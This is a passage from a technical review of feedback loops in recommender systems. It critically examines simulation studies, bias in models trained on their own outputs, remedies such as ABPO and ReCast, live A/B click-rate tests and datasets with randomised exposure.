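In this simulation, each user takes two items at random from the top ten. New interactions can dwindle only if the model keeps recommending items the user already has, so a rule against repeats would have prevented the problem for every method. The users also have no preferences, so there is no right item for the model to find. A recommender that picked items at random would do well on both measures, but the comparison didn't include one.

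The evidence on accuracy comes from ordinary tests with a single round of training. On the MovieLens data, with a standard recommender, DPR raised the share of held-out items in the top five from 6.0% without correction to 7.1%, compared with 6.8% for the best competing correction. Neither this modest gain nor the simulation's finding that DPR spreads exposure over many rounds shows that users are better off after 50 rounds.

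### Language models as shoppers

Simulated users can have richer tastes if a language model plays them. In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) built RecLoop, a simulator based on 4,905 Amazon customers who bought office products and 19,412 who bought toys and games. A language model writes a shopper profile of each customer from their real history. An agent based on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, then acts as that customer. The agent keeps its choices from the last five rounds in memory and revises its profile every five rounds.

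In each of 15 rounds, the recommender shows every agent five items and the agent must pick one. The researchers then retrain the recommender on the extended histories. The average customer had 10.9 real interactions in the office data and 8.6 in the toy data, so by the end the simulated choices outnumber the real ones.

Yang and colleagues compared two conventional recommenders, SASRec and Mamba4Rec, with two generative ones, TIGER and a version of OneRec trained without reinforcement learning. The conventional models score every item in the catalogue. The range of categories on users' lists narrowed in most cases, with the sharpest early drops in the conventional models. The exception was OneRec on the most fine-grained toy categories, where entropy stayed at about 1.5 times its starting level.

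The results for similarity and concentration were more mixed:

| Measure | SASRec | Mamba4Rec | TIGER | OneRec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity between users, office, round 15 | 0.223 | 0.138 | 0.108 | 0.064 |
| Similarity between users, toys, round 15 | 0.050 | 0.037 | 0.014 | 0.057 |
| Gini coefficient, toys, round 1 | 0.598 | 0.569 | 0.933 | 0.903 |
| Gini coefficient, toys, round 15 | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.970 | 0.916 |

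Two lists of five items have a similarity of 0.11 if they share one item and 0.25 if they share two. In the office data, two customers' lists therefore shared nearly two items under SASRec and fewer than one under OneRec.

Yang and colleagues conclude that generative recommenders are generally less prone to narrowing. The office data support this. In the toy data, however, OneRec ended with the highest similarity between users, and the two generative models had the most concentrated exposure. Their exposure was already highly concentrated in the first round, so they look better when measured by change than by final level. In the office data, all four models ended with Gini coefficients between 0.966 and 0.993.

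### Narrowing inside the item codes

A generative recommender can also narrow in a way that item counts do not show. In RecLoop, TIGER and OneRec represent each item with three codes. The first usually selects a broad group of items, and the later codes make finer distinctions. With TIGER on the office data, entropy fell by 54% for the first code, 40% for the second and 13% for the third. The ten most common first codes accounted for 27% of recommendations at the start and 87% at the end. The model continued to vary its choices within a group but drew them from far fewer groups. OneRec narrowed less, with entropy reductions of 18%, 19% and 13%.

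Tokenisation, the way items get their codes, can change this pattern. Yang and colleagues compared codes based on product titles and descriptions with codes based on purchase patterns learned by SASRec, and neither kind consistently preserved more variety. On the office data, TIGER lost much more variety in the third code with purchase-based codes, possibly because items often bought together are close together in purchase data, so popular items get related codes before the loop begins. The choice made little difference to OneRec on the office data, and on the toy data OneRec lost less variety in the finer codes when they were based on purchases.

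Larger models used more of the available codes. After 15 rounds on the toy data, a OneRec model with 3 billion parameters still used 129, 241 and 233 of the 256 codes in the three positions, while a model with 0.5 billion parameters used 63, 119 and 70. The entropy of the first code was 6.7 bits for the larger model and 5.3 for the smaller one. These figures must describe all users' lists together, because a list of five items cannot have an entropy above 2.3 bits, so they don't show that individual users saw a wider range. The largest model also had the highest entropy throughout, so some of its advantage may have existed before the loop had any effect. Differences between model sizes were weaker on the office data.

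The agents must pick an item, which affects all these results. An agent that dislikes all five items still adds one of them to the log as a positive choice, whereas a real customer could leave. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they ran each setting only once and did not calibrate the agents against real customers. They present the results as comparisons between models rather than as estimates of how much real recommendations narrow.

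Such comparisons cannot isolate the effect of the loop, because all four recommenders are part of it. A control could retrain the same models for 15 rounds on choices from randomly selected lists. If their recommendations also narrowed, some of the effect would come from repeated training on longer histories. The agents also have no known true value for each item, unlike the users in Chaney and colleagues' simulation, so the simulation cannot show whether a narrower list serves the agents worse.

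### Language models that supply the training data

Language models can also be part of the recommender in the loop. In *EchoTrace*, Park, Lee and Lee (2026) studied three such uses: writing user profiles, inventing interactions for items that have none, and choosing the recommendations. They used MovieLens ratings, Amazon book purchases and Yelp business reviews, and divided the later part of each dataset into five periods.

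In the main experiment, the system gives each active user as many recommendations as the items they actually consumed in the period. It then records every recommendation as consumed, without simulating the user's judgement. Park and colleagues describe this as a stress test. In a second version, half of the added items come from the user's real activity.

They measured errors both before and during the loop. A language model that inferred MovieLens users' details from their viewing got the occupation wrong for 93% of users, the age group for 74% and the gender for 25%. It often guessed "film critic", which is not an occupation in the dataset. The language model that chose recommendations named nonexistent items in 4% of cases for films, 7% for books and 13% for Yelp businesses.

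Most of these errors persisted without growing much. The error rate for occupation stayed above 93%, and the share of MovieLens users that the model took to be male rose only from 85.9% to 86.8%. The bias towards popular items kept increasing. Over the five periods, accuracy on MovieLens fell by up to 6% when all the new log entries were recommendations, but rose by 24% when half of them were real. This supports mixing in real behaviour, but Park and colleagues did not report a version with only real entries, so how much harm the recommended half did is unknown.

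They also examined which past item the recommender gave the most attention when making a new recommendation. For 86% to 92% of users, it was an item the system had added. Park and colleagues suggest that the model may be reinforcing its own output. A simpler explanation is that the model attends mostly to recent items, all of which came from the system in this version. When half of the new items were real, the figure fell to between 45% and 65%, roughly what one would expect if an item's source had no effect on the attention it received.

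The researchers' test of whether users split into separate groups had a better control, a conventional recommender run in the same loop. The distance between two groups of users grew from 3.7 to 9.3 with the language-model recommender, while the conventional one showed much weaker separation or none. The researchers defined the groups using the final period, which makes a large gap at the end more likely, but they did so for both systems.

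### Separating the loop from a changing audience

A feedback loop can change both the data a model learns from and who keeps using it. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these effects in *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*. In one task, a language model continued news articles from left-leaning and right-leaning outlets, then trained on its own continuations, for three generations. To represent users who leave because the model serves them badly, they lowered the share of left-leaning prompts from 40% to 22%. They assumed this decline and fixed its schedule in advance, so the experiment cannot show whether users would leave.

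For comparison, Wang and colleagues used the same shrinking share of left-leaning articles but trained on the real text. A classifier then labelled new continuations of a balanced set of articles as left- or right-leaning. The table gives the share it labelled right-leaning for Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters:

| Training method | First model | After three generations, own text | After three generations, real text |
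|---|---|---|---|
| Continue from the previous model | 55.9% | 71.4% | 59.8% |
| Restart from the base model | 55.9% | 64.9% | 60.9% |

Most of the increase in the first row comes from training on the model's own text, because the audience changed the same way in both versions. Restarting from the base model each time reduced the difference to 4 percentage points.

The shrinking audience seems to matter less. In a test with an older model, Llama 2, the right-leaning share rose from 58.0% to 74.0% when the share of left-leaning prompts fell, and to 74.6% when it stayed constant. Both versions used new prompts in each generation, while reusing the old prompts gave 70.6%. Wang and colleagues conclude that a changing audience accelerates the bias, but in this test the new prompts explain the larger rise at least as well.

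The loop did not increase every kind of bias. In a mathematics task, the accuracy gap between easy and hard problems shrank, mainly because the models got worse overall. Another exception came from direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer the better of two responses. When the researchers judged responses only by readability, the right-leaning share fell slightly, from 63.1% to 61.3%, and readability improved.

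Their proposed remedy, reward-guided reweighting, selects which of the model's outputs enter the next training set. For each prompt, the model writes at least four continuations, and each receives the score

$$R = r_1 + 3\,r_2$$

Here $r_1$ measures readability on a scale from 0 to 1, and $r_2$ is +1 if the continuation is similar enough to the real article and −1 otherwise. The method keeps the highest-scoring continuations and takes extra ones from the disadvantaged group. It reduced bias more than four other methods on the news task. On a second task, which measured a preference for factual over creative writing, it came second to keeping all the earlier data.

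Two features help explain the method's success on news. It needs the real continuation of each article to calculate $r_2$, so human text still guides the loop. It also adds left-leaning examples to the training set, which directly counteracts the measured bias. The method may be useful to an operator who has both real text and labels for the groups, but its success doesn't show that a model can correct its bias using only its own output.

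### How often remedies face more than one round

Most proposed remedies never go through this kind of test. Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025), in *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, searched for methods that researchers had tested in simulations with retraining or on live users. They found 24 studies among 347 search results, but many of the results were about other subjects, so the proportion doesn't show how often remedies are tested. A survey of popularity bias that they cite is a better guide. In that survey, 115 of 127 studies used offline tests without updating the model, so at most 12, or about 9%, did anything more.

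Of the 24 studies, 14 used simulations, seven used live A/B tests and three, including a study of YouTube's recommender, used both. Thirteen measured only performance, such as clicks or ranking accuracy, and four measured only fairness, which in this review includes how evenly exposure is spread. Only seven measured both, so most could not show whether a remedy improves one while worsening the other.

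A single-round test can also miss that a remedy stops working later. Stoecker and colleagues cite a 2022 study of a system that suggests social connections, in which measures that reduced bias at first did not do so in the long term. They also point to a shortage of shared simulators. While each research group simulates its own users, a remedy's success may depend on the choice rule it was tested with. For example, running DPR with Chaney and colleagues' simulated users would show whether those users want the less popular items it recommends.

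## Using the logged action as a reference instead of a label: the ABPO experiments

Anchored Bandit Policy Optimization (ABPO) is one of the few remedies that its developers have tested over several rounds of live updates. (In a "bandit" problem, the learner sees a reward only for the action it took.) Kim and colleagues published ABPO in May 2026 for recommenders built from language models. It never trains the model to output the logged action directly. The model makes new suggestions, and the logged action is only a reference for judging them.

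### Group-relative training and the clicked item

ABPO modifies group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training a language model on maths problems. The older method, PPO, needs a second model of about the same size to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO instead estimates this from the model's own outputs. The model answers the same question $G$ times, a reward function scores every answer, and an answer's advantage is its distance from the group's average, measured in standard deviations:

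$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If one of 16 answers is correct and earns 1 while the rest earn 0, the correct one has an advantage of 3.87 and each of the others −0.26. If all 16 earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

The obvious way to use GRPO on a click log is to give a suggestion a reward of 1 if it matches the clicked item and 0 otherwise. Kim and colleagues found that this made the model copy the log. Over successive updates, the share of its suggestions that matched the clicked item rose towards 60%, while accuracy and diversity fell.

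Any correct solution to a maths problem earns the reward, but a log entry records only one item that the customer liked, out of those the old policy showed. A suggestion better than the logged item earns 0, and if another suggestion in the group matches the log, the better one gets a negative advantage. Repetition makes this worse. *Towards Sample-Efficient and Stable Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Recommendation* (2026) reports that recommenders often repeat items within a group, and that standard GRPO then collapses onto a few of them.

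### How ABPO uses the logged action

For each log entry, ABPO forms a group of 16 from 15 new rollouts and the logged action, which Kim and colleagues call the anchor. The anchor's reward counts toward the group's average and standard deviation, but only the 15 rollouts go through GRPO's usual clipped update.

The anchor's influence depends on a weight. Let $x$ be the context, $a_{\log}$ the logged action, $\pi_0$ the logging policy and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ the version of the model that produced the current rollouts. The weight starts as the familiar ratio of probabilities, and ABPO divides it by the average ratio $\bar w_y$ among entries in the same training batch that drew the same kind of response $y$ (a click or nothing):

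$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_{\log} \mid x)}{\pi_0(a_{\log} \mid x)}, \qquad \hat w = \frac{w}{\bar w_y}$$

The baseline is then a weighted average of the anchor's reward and those of the rollouts:

$$b = \frac{\hat w\, r_{\log} + \sum_{j=2}^{G} r_j}{\hat w + G - 1}$$

The standard deviation uses the same weights:

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{\hat w\,(r_{\log}-b)^2 + \sum_{j=2}^{G}(r_j-b)^2}{\hat w + G - 1}$$

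Each rollout's advantage is $(r_j - b)/\sigma$. Kim and colleagues also add small constants to avoid division by zero and reward every output that follows the required format. The format reward makes no difference within a group if all outputs comply.

Kim and colleagues call the weighting SNIPS, but it only partly resembles that estimator because ABPO normalises clicked and unclicked entries separately. In the three-item shop, the equal-shares policy's weights average 1.13 among clicked entries, which is exactly the factor by which its click rate exceeds the incumbent's (12.3% against 10.9%). Normalising divides these weights by 1.13, which removes the evidence that the new policy is better. Kim and colleagues describe the separate normalisation as a practical way to control scale, and state that they do not claim the full objective is an unbiased estimator of a policy's value.

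The normalisation may also remove much of the correction for propensity. The listed batch size for updates is 4, and every batch includes both kinds of response. If the average covers only those four entries, the only entry of its kind in a batch always has a weight of 1, whatever its propensity.

### How much the anchor slows copying

The calculation in this subsection applies the published formulas to a simple case and is not a result from Kim and colleagues. It assumes a clicked anchor with a weight of 1, rewards of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and correctly formatted outputs. GRPO uses 16 rollouts, and ABPO uses 15 plus the anchor.

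| Matching rollouts | GRPO: match | GRPO: other | ABPO: match | ABPO: other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | – | −0.26 |
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 2.08 | −0.48 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.88 | −1.13 |

The anchor acts like an extra match but gets no update, so a single match under ABPO has the same advantage as each of two matches under GRPO. With one match, the advantage is $\sqrt{15}$ under GRPO and $\sqrt{7}$ under ABPO.

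Kim and colleagues attribute the smaller advantage to the higher baseline. A clicked anchor raises the group's average reward, so a rollout that merely repeats the clicked item exceeds that average by less. This is true of the individual advantage, but the rollouts come from the model itself, so subtracting a baseline that doesn't depend on the sampled action doesn't change the average update, as Bay and Yearick (2026) note in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*.

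The group average depends slightly on each rollout because it includes that rollout's own reward. This multiplies the average update by 15/16 in both methods. Without the division by $\sigma$, GRPO and ABPO would therefore move the model towards the clicked item at exactly the same average rate.

The damping comes from dividing the advantages by the group's standard deviation. When one rollout matches, adding the anchor raises the standard deviation from 0.24 to 0.33, which shrinks every advantage in the group. Bay and Yearick show that this division is the step in GRPO that changes what the model optimises, and *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) describes it as an adaptive step size. The theoretical analysis of ABPO covers the shift in the baseline but not the division.

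The total effect is modest. Suppose the model suggests the clicked item with a small probability $p$. In the first update, GRPO raises that item's logit by about $3.87p$ times the step size on average, while ABPO raises it by about $2.90p$ times the step size, or 25% less. Of ABPO's increase, $2.65p$ comes from groups with a match and $0.26p$ from groups without one. In groups without a match, ABPO makes all 15 rollouts slightly less likely, which makes every other item more likely.

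The difference nearly disappears as copying becomes common. Once the model suggests the clicked item 60% of the time, the average pull is 0.47 under GRPO and 0.48 under ABPO. The anchor slows the start of copying but does not set a level at which copying stops increasing.

A larger weight increases the damping at first. With one match, the advantage is $\sqrt{14/(1+\hat w)}$, which falls to 1.87 at a weight of 3. However, a larger weight also strengthens the push against the rollouts in groups without a match, so the pull towards a rare clicked item never falls much below half of GRPO's. The weight rises when the model has come to favour the logged item more than the logging policy did, which is the right time for more damping. But if the model comes to favour all the clicked items equally, the average ratio rises too and the normalised weights stay near 1.

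### Ignored items and the model's confidence

If the customer did not respond, a rollout that repeats the logged item earns −1 instead of +1. The anchor then lowers the baseline, so in the same simple case, every rollout in a group without a match gets an advantage of +0.26. The model becomes slightly more likely to suggest something other than the logged item.

Since the customer may have ignored an item for reasons unrelated to taste, Kim and colleagues soften this penalty with self-certainty, a measure of how confident the model was while writing the suggestion. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. Self-certainty measures how far these probabilities are from uniform, averaged over the $T$ tokens of the suggestion:

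$$r_{\text{sc}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{KL}\big(U \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, a_{<t})\big)$$

Here $U$ gives all tokens the same probability and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If there were only two possible tokens, probabilities of 50% and 50% would score 0, while 90% and 10% would score 0.51 and 99% and 1% would score 1.61. For an entry with no response, the reward of a rollout is

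$$r_j = -\mathbb{1}[a_j = a_{\log}] + r_{\text{format}} + \lambda\, r_{\text{sc}}$$

so a confident repetition of the ignored item loses less than a hesitant one.

But the bonus also goes to every other rollout in the group. When no rollout repeats the ignored item, as will usually happen if matches are rare, the rollouts' rewards differ only in confidence and format. Training then favours whichever suggestion the model was surest of, although the log contains no information about any of them. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) shows that rewarding self-certainty strengthens the model's confidence relative to its previous policy. In a feedback loop, the bias comes from that policy's preferences.

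*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025), from which Kim and colleagues took the self-certainty measure, trained models on maths problems with self-certainty as the only reward. Maximising it directly raised accuracy at first but then led to collapse, whereas using it to compare answers within a group, as ABPO does, was stable. In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran the stable version for longer and on other models. Accuracy rose early and then declined on all three models. In runs on two of them, accuracy on held-out problems eventually fell to zero while self-certainty kept rising.

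ABPO is less exposed to this danger because self-certainty is only one part of its reward and applies only to unclicked entries, and because the model trains on the data only once in the offline experiments. An operator who updates the model every month for years would have more reason to worry.

### Tests on constructed logs

The offline experiments used purchase histories from five Amazon categories (fashion, clothing, groceries, health and CDs) and film ratings from MovieLens, with between 10,600 and 21,200 users in each dataset. These datasets don't record which items users were shown, so Kim and colleagues had to construct those exposures.

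The researchers first trained a model to predict each user's next item. At later points in the history, they had this model score 200 candidates, made up of the item the user took next and 199 random items the user never took. They converted the scores into probabilities and sampled one item as the logged action. They recorded a click if it was the true next item and no response otherwise. They then trained models on this log with each update method. Finally, they tested whether each model could find a later purchase among 200 candidates, some of which were popular items chosen to make the task harder.

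This design provides exact propensities and gives every candidate some chance of exposure, both of which real logs often lack. It also guarantees that the right item is among the candidates, which makes the task easier than in *Decision4Rec*, where retrieval usually missed that item.

The constructed responses are also cleaner than real ones. A click always marks the item the user took next, so a model that copies clicked exposures learns correct answers. A missing response nearly always means the model drew a random item the user never took. The simulated users never overlook a suitable item or plan to come back later, so the experiments can't show whether self-certainty helps with the ambiguity it is meant to address.

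Kim and colleagues started from four versions of a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, each trained in a different way. Pairing each version with each dataset gives 24 combinations. They compared ABPO with three other update methods that they implemented themselves. DEALRec retrains on a selected subset of user histories. UL-Rec learns from successful recommendations and discourages those followed by negative signals. RL-Rec fits a reward model to the clicks and then applies GRPO. The table shows how often the right item ranked first and how often it ranked in the top five, averaging the published results over all 24 combinations.

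| Update method | First place | Top five |
|---|---|---|
| No update | 9.5% | 25.6% |
| DEALRec | 9.9% | 22.5% |
| UL-Rec | 10.5% | 19.5% |
| RL-Rec | 12.6% | 24.1% |
| ABPO | 13.4% | 30.1% |

ABPO had the best top-five hit rate and the best NDCG in all 24 combinations. NDCG gives more credit to higher positions within the top five. In seven combinations, however, another method put the right item first more often than ABPO did. With one of the starting models on clothing, for example, RL-Rec put the right item first for 15.3% of users and ABPO for 11.2%.

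In 18 of the 24 combinations, leaving the model unchanged gave a better top-five hit rate than any of the three methods compared with ABPO. Training on the model's own log usually made its recommendations worse by this measure, even though every click in the log was a correct answer.

The evidence on popularity bias is weaker. Kim and colleagues scored the top five recommendations by how unpopular the items were, on a scale from 0 to 100, for two training methods on each dataset. ABPO scored higher than the other update methods in 11 of 12 comparisons, but its lead over the runner-up was less than two points except on fashion data. They did not report a score for the model before the update, so a model updated with ABPO might still favour popular items more than it did before.

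Kim and colleagues also tested parts of the method separately with one of the starting models. Plain GRPO often did better than leaving the model without an update, but on some datasets it helped little or made results worse. Adding the anchor helped on most datasets, the propensity weight brought further gains on most, and self-certainty helped in many cases. The full method did best. They present these results only in a chart, without figures for the individual gains.

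The ABPO experiments lack a useful control, plain GRPO with a lower learning rate. If anchoring mainly makes the first steps about 25% smaller when matches are rare, this control might achieve part of the same gain. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the logged action adds useful information or just makes the updates smaller.

### Gains at the top of the list

RL-Rec raised the first-place hit rate in 18 of the 24 combinations, but the top-five rate in only five. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers*, found a similar trade-off further down the list. They trained a recommender with GRPO on five Amazon datasets, rewarding it for matching the customer's next purchase, and then ranked the entire catalogue for each test customer. On office products, the share of customers whose next purchase was in the top ten rose from 16.0% to 16.4%, but the share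 whose next purchase was in the top 500 fell from 52.8% to 47.7%.

Negative advantages caused the loss. A plausible item such as black printer ink appears among the rollouts for many customers but is rarely the item recorded. GRPO lowers its probability each time it doesn't match the recorded item, and because all customers share one network, the probability also falls for those who were about to buy it. When Chen and colleagues removed the negative advantages, the loss disappeared, but so did the gain at the top of the ranking. When they kept only the negative advantages, the top-500 hit rate fell by 19 to 21 points on the two datasets they tested.

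ABPO could make this problem worse on clicked entries. In the simple case above, when another rollout matches, a rollout that doesn't match has an advantage of −0.38 instead of −0.26. When none matches, its advantage is −0.26 instead of 0. On unclicked entries the anchor has the opposite effect. The net effect depends on the mix of entries and on self-certainty, and it matters most to operators whose generative model has to supply hundreds of candidates to a later ranking stage. The experiments measured only the top five of 200 candidates.

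Chen and colleagues' own remedy is also a kind of anchor, but it applies to items that the model did not generate. For every customer, they sample 16 such items and penalise the model if the items' relative scores change from those of the original model. This recovered 4.4 of the 5.1 points lost on office products and kept the gain at the top. It also preserves how the original model scored those items relative to each other, which is less attractive if that model learned from a biased log.

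### The live test

From February to April 2026, Kim and colleagues ran ABPO on a production recommender alongside three alternatives: a list of currently popular items, a conventional model that the operator retrained periodically, and a language-model recommender updated with plain GRPO. They assigned users to the four systems at random. The systems had the following click rates:

| System | February | March | April |
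|---|---|---|---|
| ABPO | 7.23% | 7.48% | 7.62% |
| Conventional model, retrained | 7.13% | 7.07% | 7.09% |
| Plain GRPO | 3.63% | 4.53% | 4.20% |
| Popular items | 3.06% | 3.47% | 3.30% |

This is much better evidence than the constructed logs, because real users responded to real exposures and all four systems ran in the same months. *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* (2026) also tested two GRPO variants live, but it ran one in early March and the other in late March, and it warns against comparing their results directly.

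ABPO's click rate was 1.6 to 2.0 times that of plain GRPO, which started from the same kind of model. But GRPO did little better than a list of popular items and far worse than the conventional model, so part of this gap reflects how badly GRPO worked in this system. Because the test didn't include a language-model recommender without updates, it can't show whether ABPO improved the starting model or merely avoided the damage that GRPO did.

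ABPO's lead over the conventional model was smaller than its lead over GRPO. It was 0.10 percentage points in February, which is compatible with chance ($p = 0.232$), then 0.40 in March and 0.53 in April. Kim and colleagues report that both later differences are highly significant, but they calculated significance as if every impression were independent. One user can account for many impressions, and some users click more often than others, so the real uncertainty is larger. The March difference would lose significance at the 5% level if this multiplied the variance by 5.7, and the April difference if it multiplied the variance by 9. We can't rule this out without knowing how many users took part and how much their click rates varied. The lead over GRPO is so large that it would remain significant after almost any such correction.

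ABPO's click rate rose in both intervals while the conventional model's stayed flat, as expected if the updates were working. Changes in season or in the site's audience should have affected both systems, but three monthly figures are a short series. ABPO received 43% of all impressions, against 25% for GRPO and 18% for the conventional model. If each system learned only from its own traffic, ABPO had more data to learn from, though the unequal split doesn't bias the click rates.

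Kim and colleagues adapted each update to the service's business rules, and they describe exact propensities only for the constructed logs. The live results therefore apply to a production version whose weights may be less accurate. The live test also measured only impressions and clicks, not how many different items users saw. Click rate can rise while the selection narrows, as in the three-item shop. *Adaptive Loss Balancing*, which did measure variety, reports that its method increased the number of detailed product categories that users saw and clicked.

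### When no rollout is right

If no rollout matches the correct item, the model learns nothing from the entry under plain GRPO. This is common when the model rarely generates the correct item. A model that generates it 0.5% of the time will miss it in 92% of groups of 16 rollouts.

*ReCast* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, April 2026) measured this in OpenOneRec, a public generative recommender. After 20,000 training steps, about 85% of groups still contained no correct item, and another 13% contained exactly one. When a group has no correct item, ReCast replaces its least relevant member with the true answer. It then trains on only two members of each group. The best correct item gets an advantage of +1, and the wrong item most similar to the true answer gets −1.

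Unlike ABPO, ReCast uses the inserted answer as a training target. Suppose the model gives the right item a probability of 0.1% and no rollout in a group of 16 matches it. By the published formulas, ABPO with a clicked anchor of weight 1 raises the item's logit by about 0.00026, while ReCast raises it by 0.0625, or 240 times as much. Under ABPO, the model therefore learns almost nothing from a click on an item it would hardly ever suggest, even though such clicks are the best evidence that it has underrated something.

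On five recommendation tasks, ReCast raised the share of first suggestions that were correct by 9% to 37% in relative terms, with the largest gain being from 0.41% to 0.56%. On average, it needed only 4.1% as many steps to match the accuracy that OpenOneRec's own reinforcement learning reached after 20,000 steps. Training on two members of a group also takes much less computation than training on all of them.

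The repair was most useful for a weak model. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, inserting the true answer helped more than the two-member update. In the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, the two-member update provided most of the gain, and the repair alone sometimes made results slightly worse. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a forced answer can pull a stronger model away from distinctions it has already learned. The share of groups that needed the repair also fell during training, from 88% to 44%.

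ReCast's experiments used recorded histories in which the correct next item is known. With a deployment log, the repair could only insert an item the user was shown and clicked, which would amount to copying the log. *Efficient Generative Retrieval for E-commerce Search with Semantic Cluster IDs* (2026) does something close to this for product search. It adds items that users clicked or only saw to each group and trains on them as if the model had generated them. This steadies the training signal but brings back the old policy's choices as targets.

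A group can also become more informative if the reward accepts more than one answer. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied requests for recommendations on Reddit, where an average of 5.3 people had answered each request about films. The usual method rewards the model for matching the suggestions of one person chosen at random. The choice of person accounted for 85% of the variance in the advantages, and 55% of comparisons gave no signal because all the model's answers earned the same reward. Accepting suggestions from anyone who had replied reduced that share to 12%. Training then reached the same accuracy in 25% to 53% as many steps, but final accuracy was often only slightly higher when both methods trained until they stopped improving.

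A click log rarely contains several answers for one context. Chen and colleagues suggest also accepting the choices of users with similar histories as answers, so that training would not penalize many plausible items. In a deployment log, though, those choices would still be limited to items the old policy had shown to somebody.

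## Measurements from randomised exposure

An operator can get evidence about items the old policy rarely or never showed by filling some positions at random. If the three-item shop shows A, B and C equally often to 1,000 visitors, it can expect about 33, 40 and 50 clicks, which ranks the items correctly without any weighting.

The lottery also measures the exposure filter directly, because the shop can score the same model on what the policy chose and on what chance chose. Let $p$ be the probability that the policy shows an item, $\bar p$ the average of $p$ over all items, and $\ell$ the model's error on the item. The two average errors then differ by

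$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}[\ell]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{lottery}}[\ell]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(p,\ell)}{\bar p}$$

so they agree only if the model's errors are uncorrelated with what the policy shows. For example, a model that predicts click rates of 10% for A, 12% for B and 12% for C is wrong only about C, by 3 percentage points. Its average error is 0.3 points over the policy's exposures and 1.0 over the lottery's.

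Showing random items reduces clicks. Once the shop shows C to everyone, giving 5% of visitors a random item instead would lower its clicks from 150 to 148.7 per 1,000. In a large catalogue, a random item is usually a far worse choice than the policy's, so operators randomise only a small share of what they show.

### What the public datasets randomised

Four public datasets contain both ordinary and random exposures. The sizes below come from a comparison in *KuaiRand* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the largest of the four datasets.

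| Dataset | Ordinary part | Random part |
|---|---|---|
| Yahoo! R3 | 311,704 ratings by 15,400 users of a music service | 54,000 ratings: 5,400 users each rated 10 random songs out of 1,000 |
| Coat | 6,960 ratings: 290 people each rated 24 coats they had picked out | 4,640 ratings: the same people each rated 16 random coats out of 300 |
| Open Bandit | 24.0 million records from a learned policy | 2.7 million records from a lottery over 80 fashion items |
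| KuaiRand | 322 million recommendations by 15 policies | 1.2 million random exposures of 7,583 videos |

In the non-randomised part of Yahoo! R3 and Coat, people chose the items themselves. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) collected the Coat data for *Recommendations as Treatments* by asking paid online workers to find the coat they most wanted in a mock web shop, then rate both coats they had looked at and random ones. Both datasets therefore measure how people select items, which is related to how a policy selects them but not the same.

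Open Bandit compares random selection with Thompson sampling, which shows an item more often the more likely it is to be the best one. But the data have no user identifiers, so researchers cannot follow one person's choices over time.

The KuaiRand dataset keeps the identifiers. Each time Kuaishou's system recommended a list of videos, it had a fixed, undisclosed probability of replacing one of them with a random video. This ran from April 22 to May 8, 2022, without users' knowledge. Gao and colleagues kept the 27,285 users who had seen at least ten random videos, and these users had seen 43 on average. Advertisements and other spam had been removed from the pool beforehand, so videos had an equal chance of being chosen only within a small, preselected group. The same users' ordinary recommendations covered 32 million videos. If the random exposures had been spread over all of those, there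 would have been about one for every 27 videos.

For *KuaiRec*, also conducted at Kuaishou, Gao, Li and colleagues (2022) instead picked 1,411 users and 3,327 videos for which many of the possible user-video pairs had already occurred, then spent 15 days inserting the missing videos into those users' feeds. The dataset covers 99.6% of all pairs, and the gaps are mostly videos whose creators a user had blocked. Missing pairs cause no sampling error, but the choice of users and videos was far from random, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that it favours popular videos.

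### How far chosen and random items differ

*Epsilon non-Greedy* (Sani, Hosseini and Rabiee, 2023) reports that 24% of the ratings in the ordinary part of Yahoo! R3 are five stars, compared with 3% in the random part. In Coat, the shares are 9% and 5%. The gap may be smaller in Coat because people looking for one coat also inspect many they don't want. Coat is the cleaner comparison because the same people supplied both parts, whereas only about a third of the Yahoo users rated random songs.

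A gap in average ratings would do little harm if it affected all models equally. In *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems*, Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand (2026) tested whether ordinary logs still rank models correctly. They ranked 123 model configurations twice, once on held-out entries from Kuaishou's ordinary log and once on the nearly complete KuaiRec table. They compared the rankings using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for a complete reversal. $\tau$ was negative in every variant they tried, ranging from −0.17 to −0.59. At −0.59, roughly four out of five pairs of models appear in opposite orders in the two rankings.

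The same exercise on MovieLens, where 51 users had judged a much larger set of films than usual, gave weakly positive values of $\tau$. When lists of ten were scored on finding films that users were very interested in, $\tau$ was between 0.17 and 0.29, so the tests put about 60% of pairs in the same order.

Exposure bias is only one possible reason for the reversal on KuaiRec. Parajuli and colleagues point out that some models treated viewing time as a rating and that their test ignored the order of events. How the dataset was built may also matter, because the ordinary log leaves out every user-video pair in the nearly complete table, so the two tests cover different videos for those 1,411 users.

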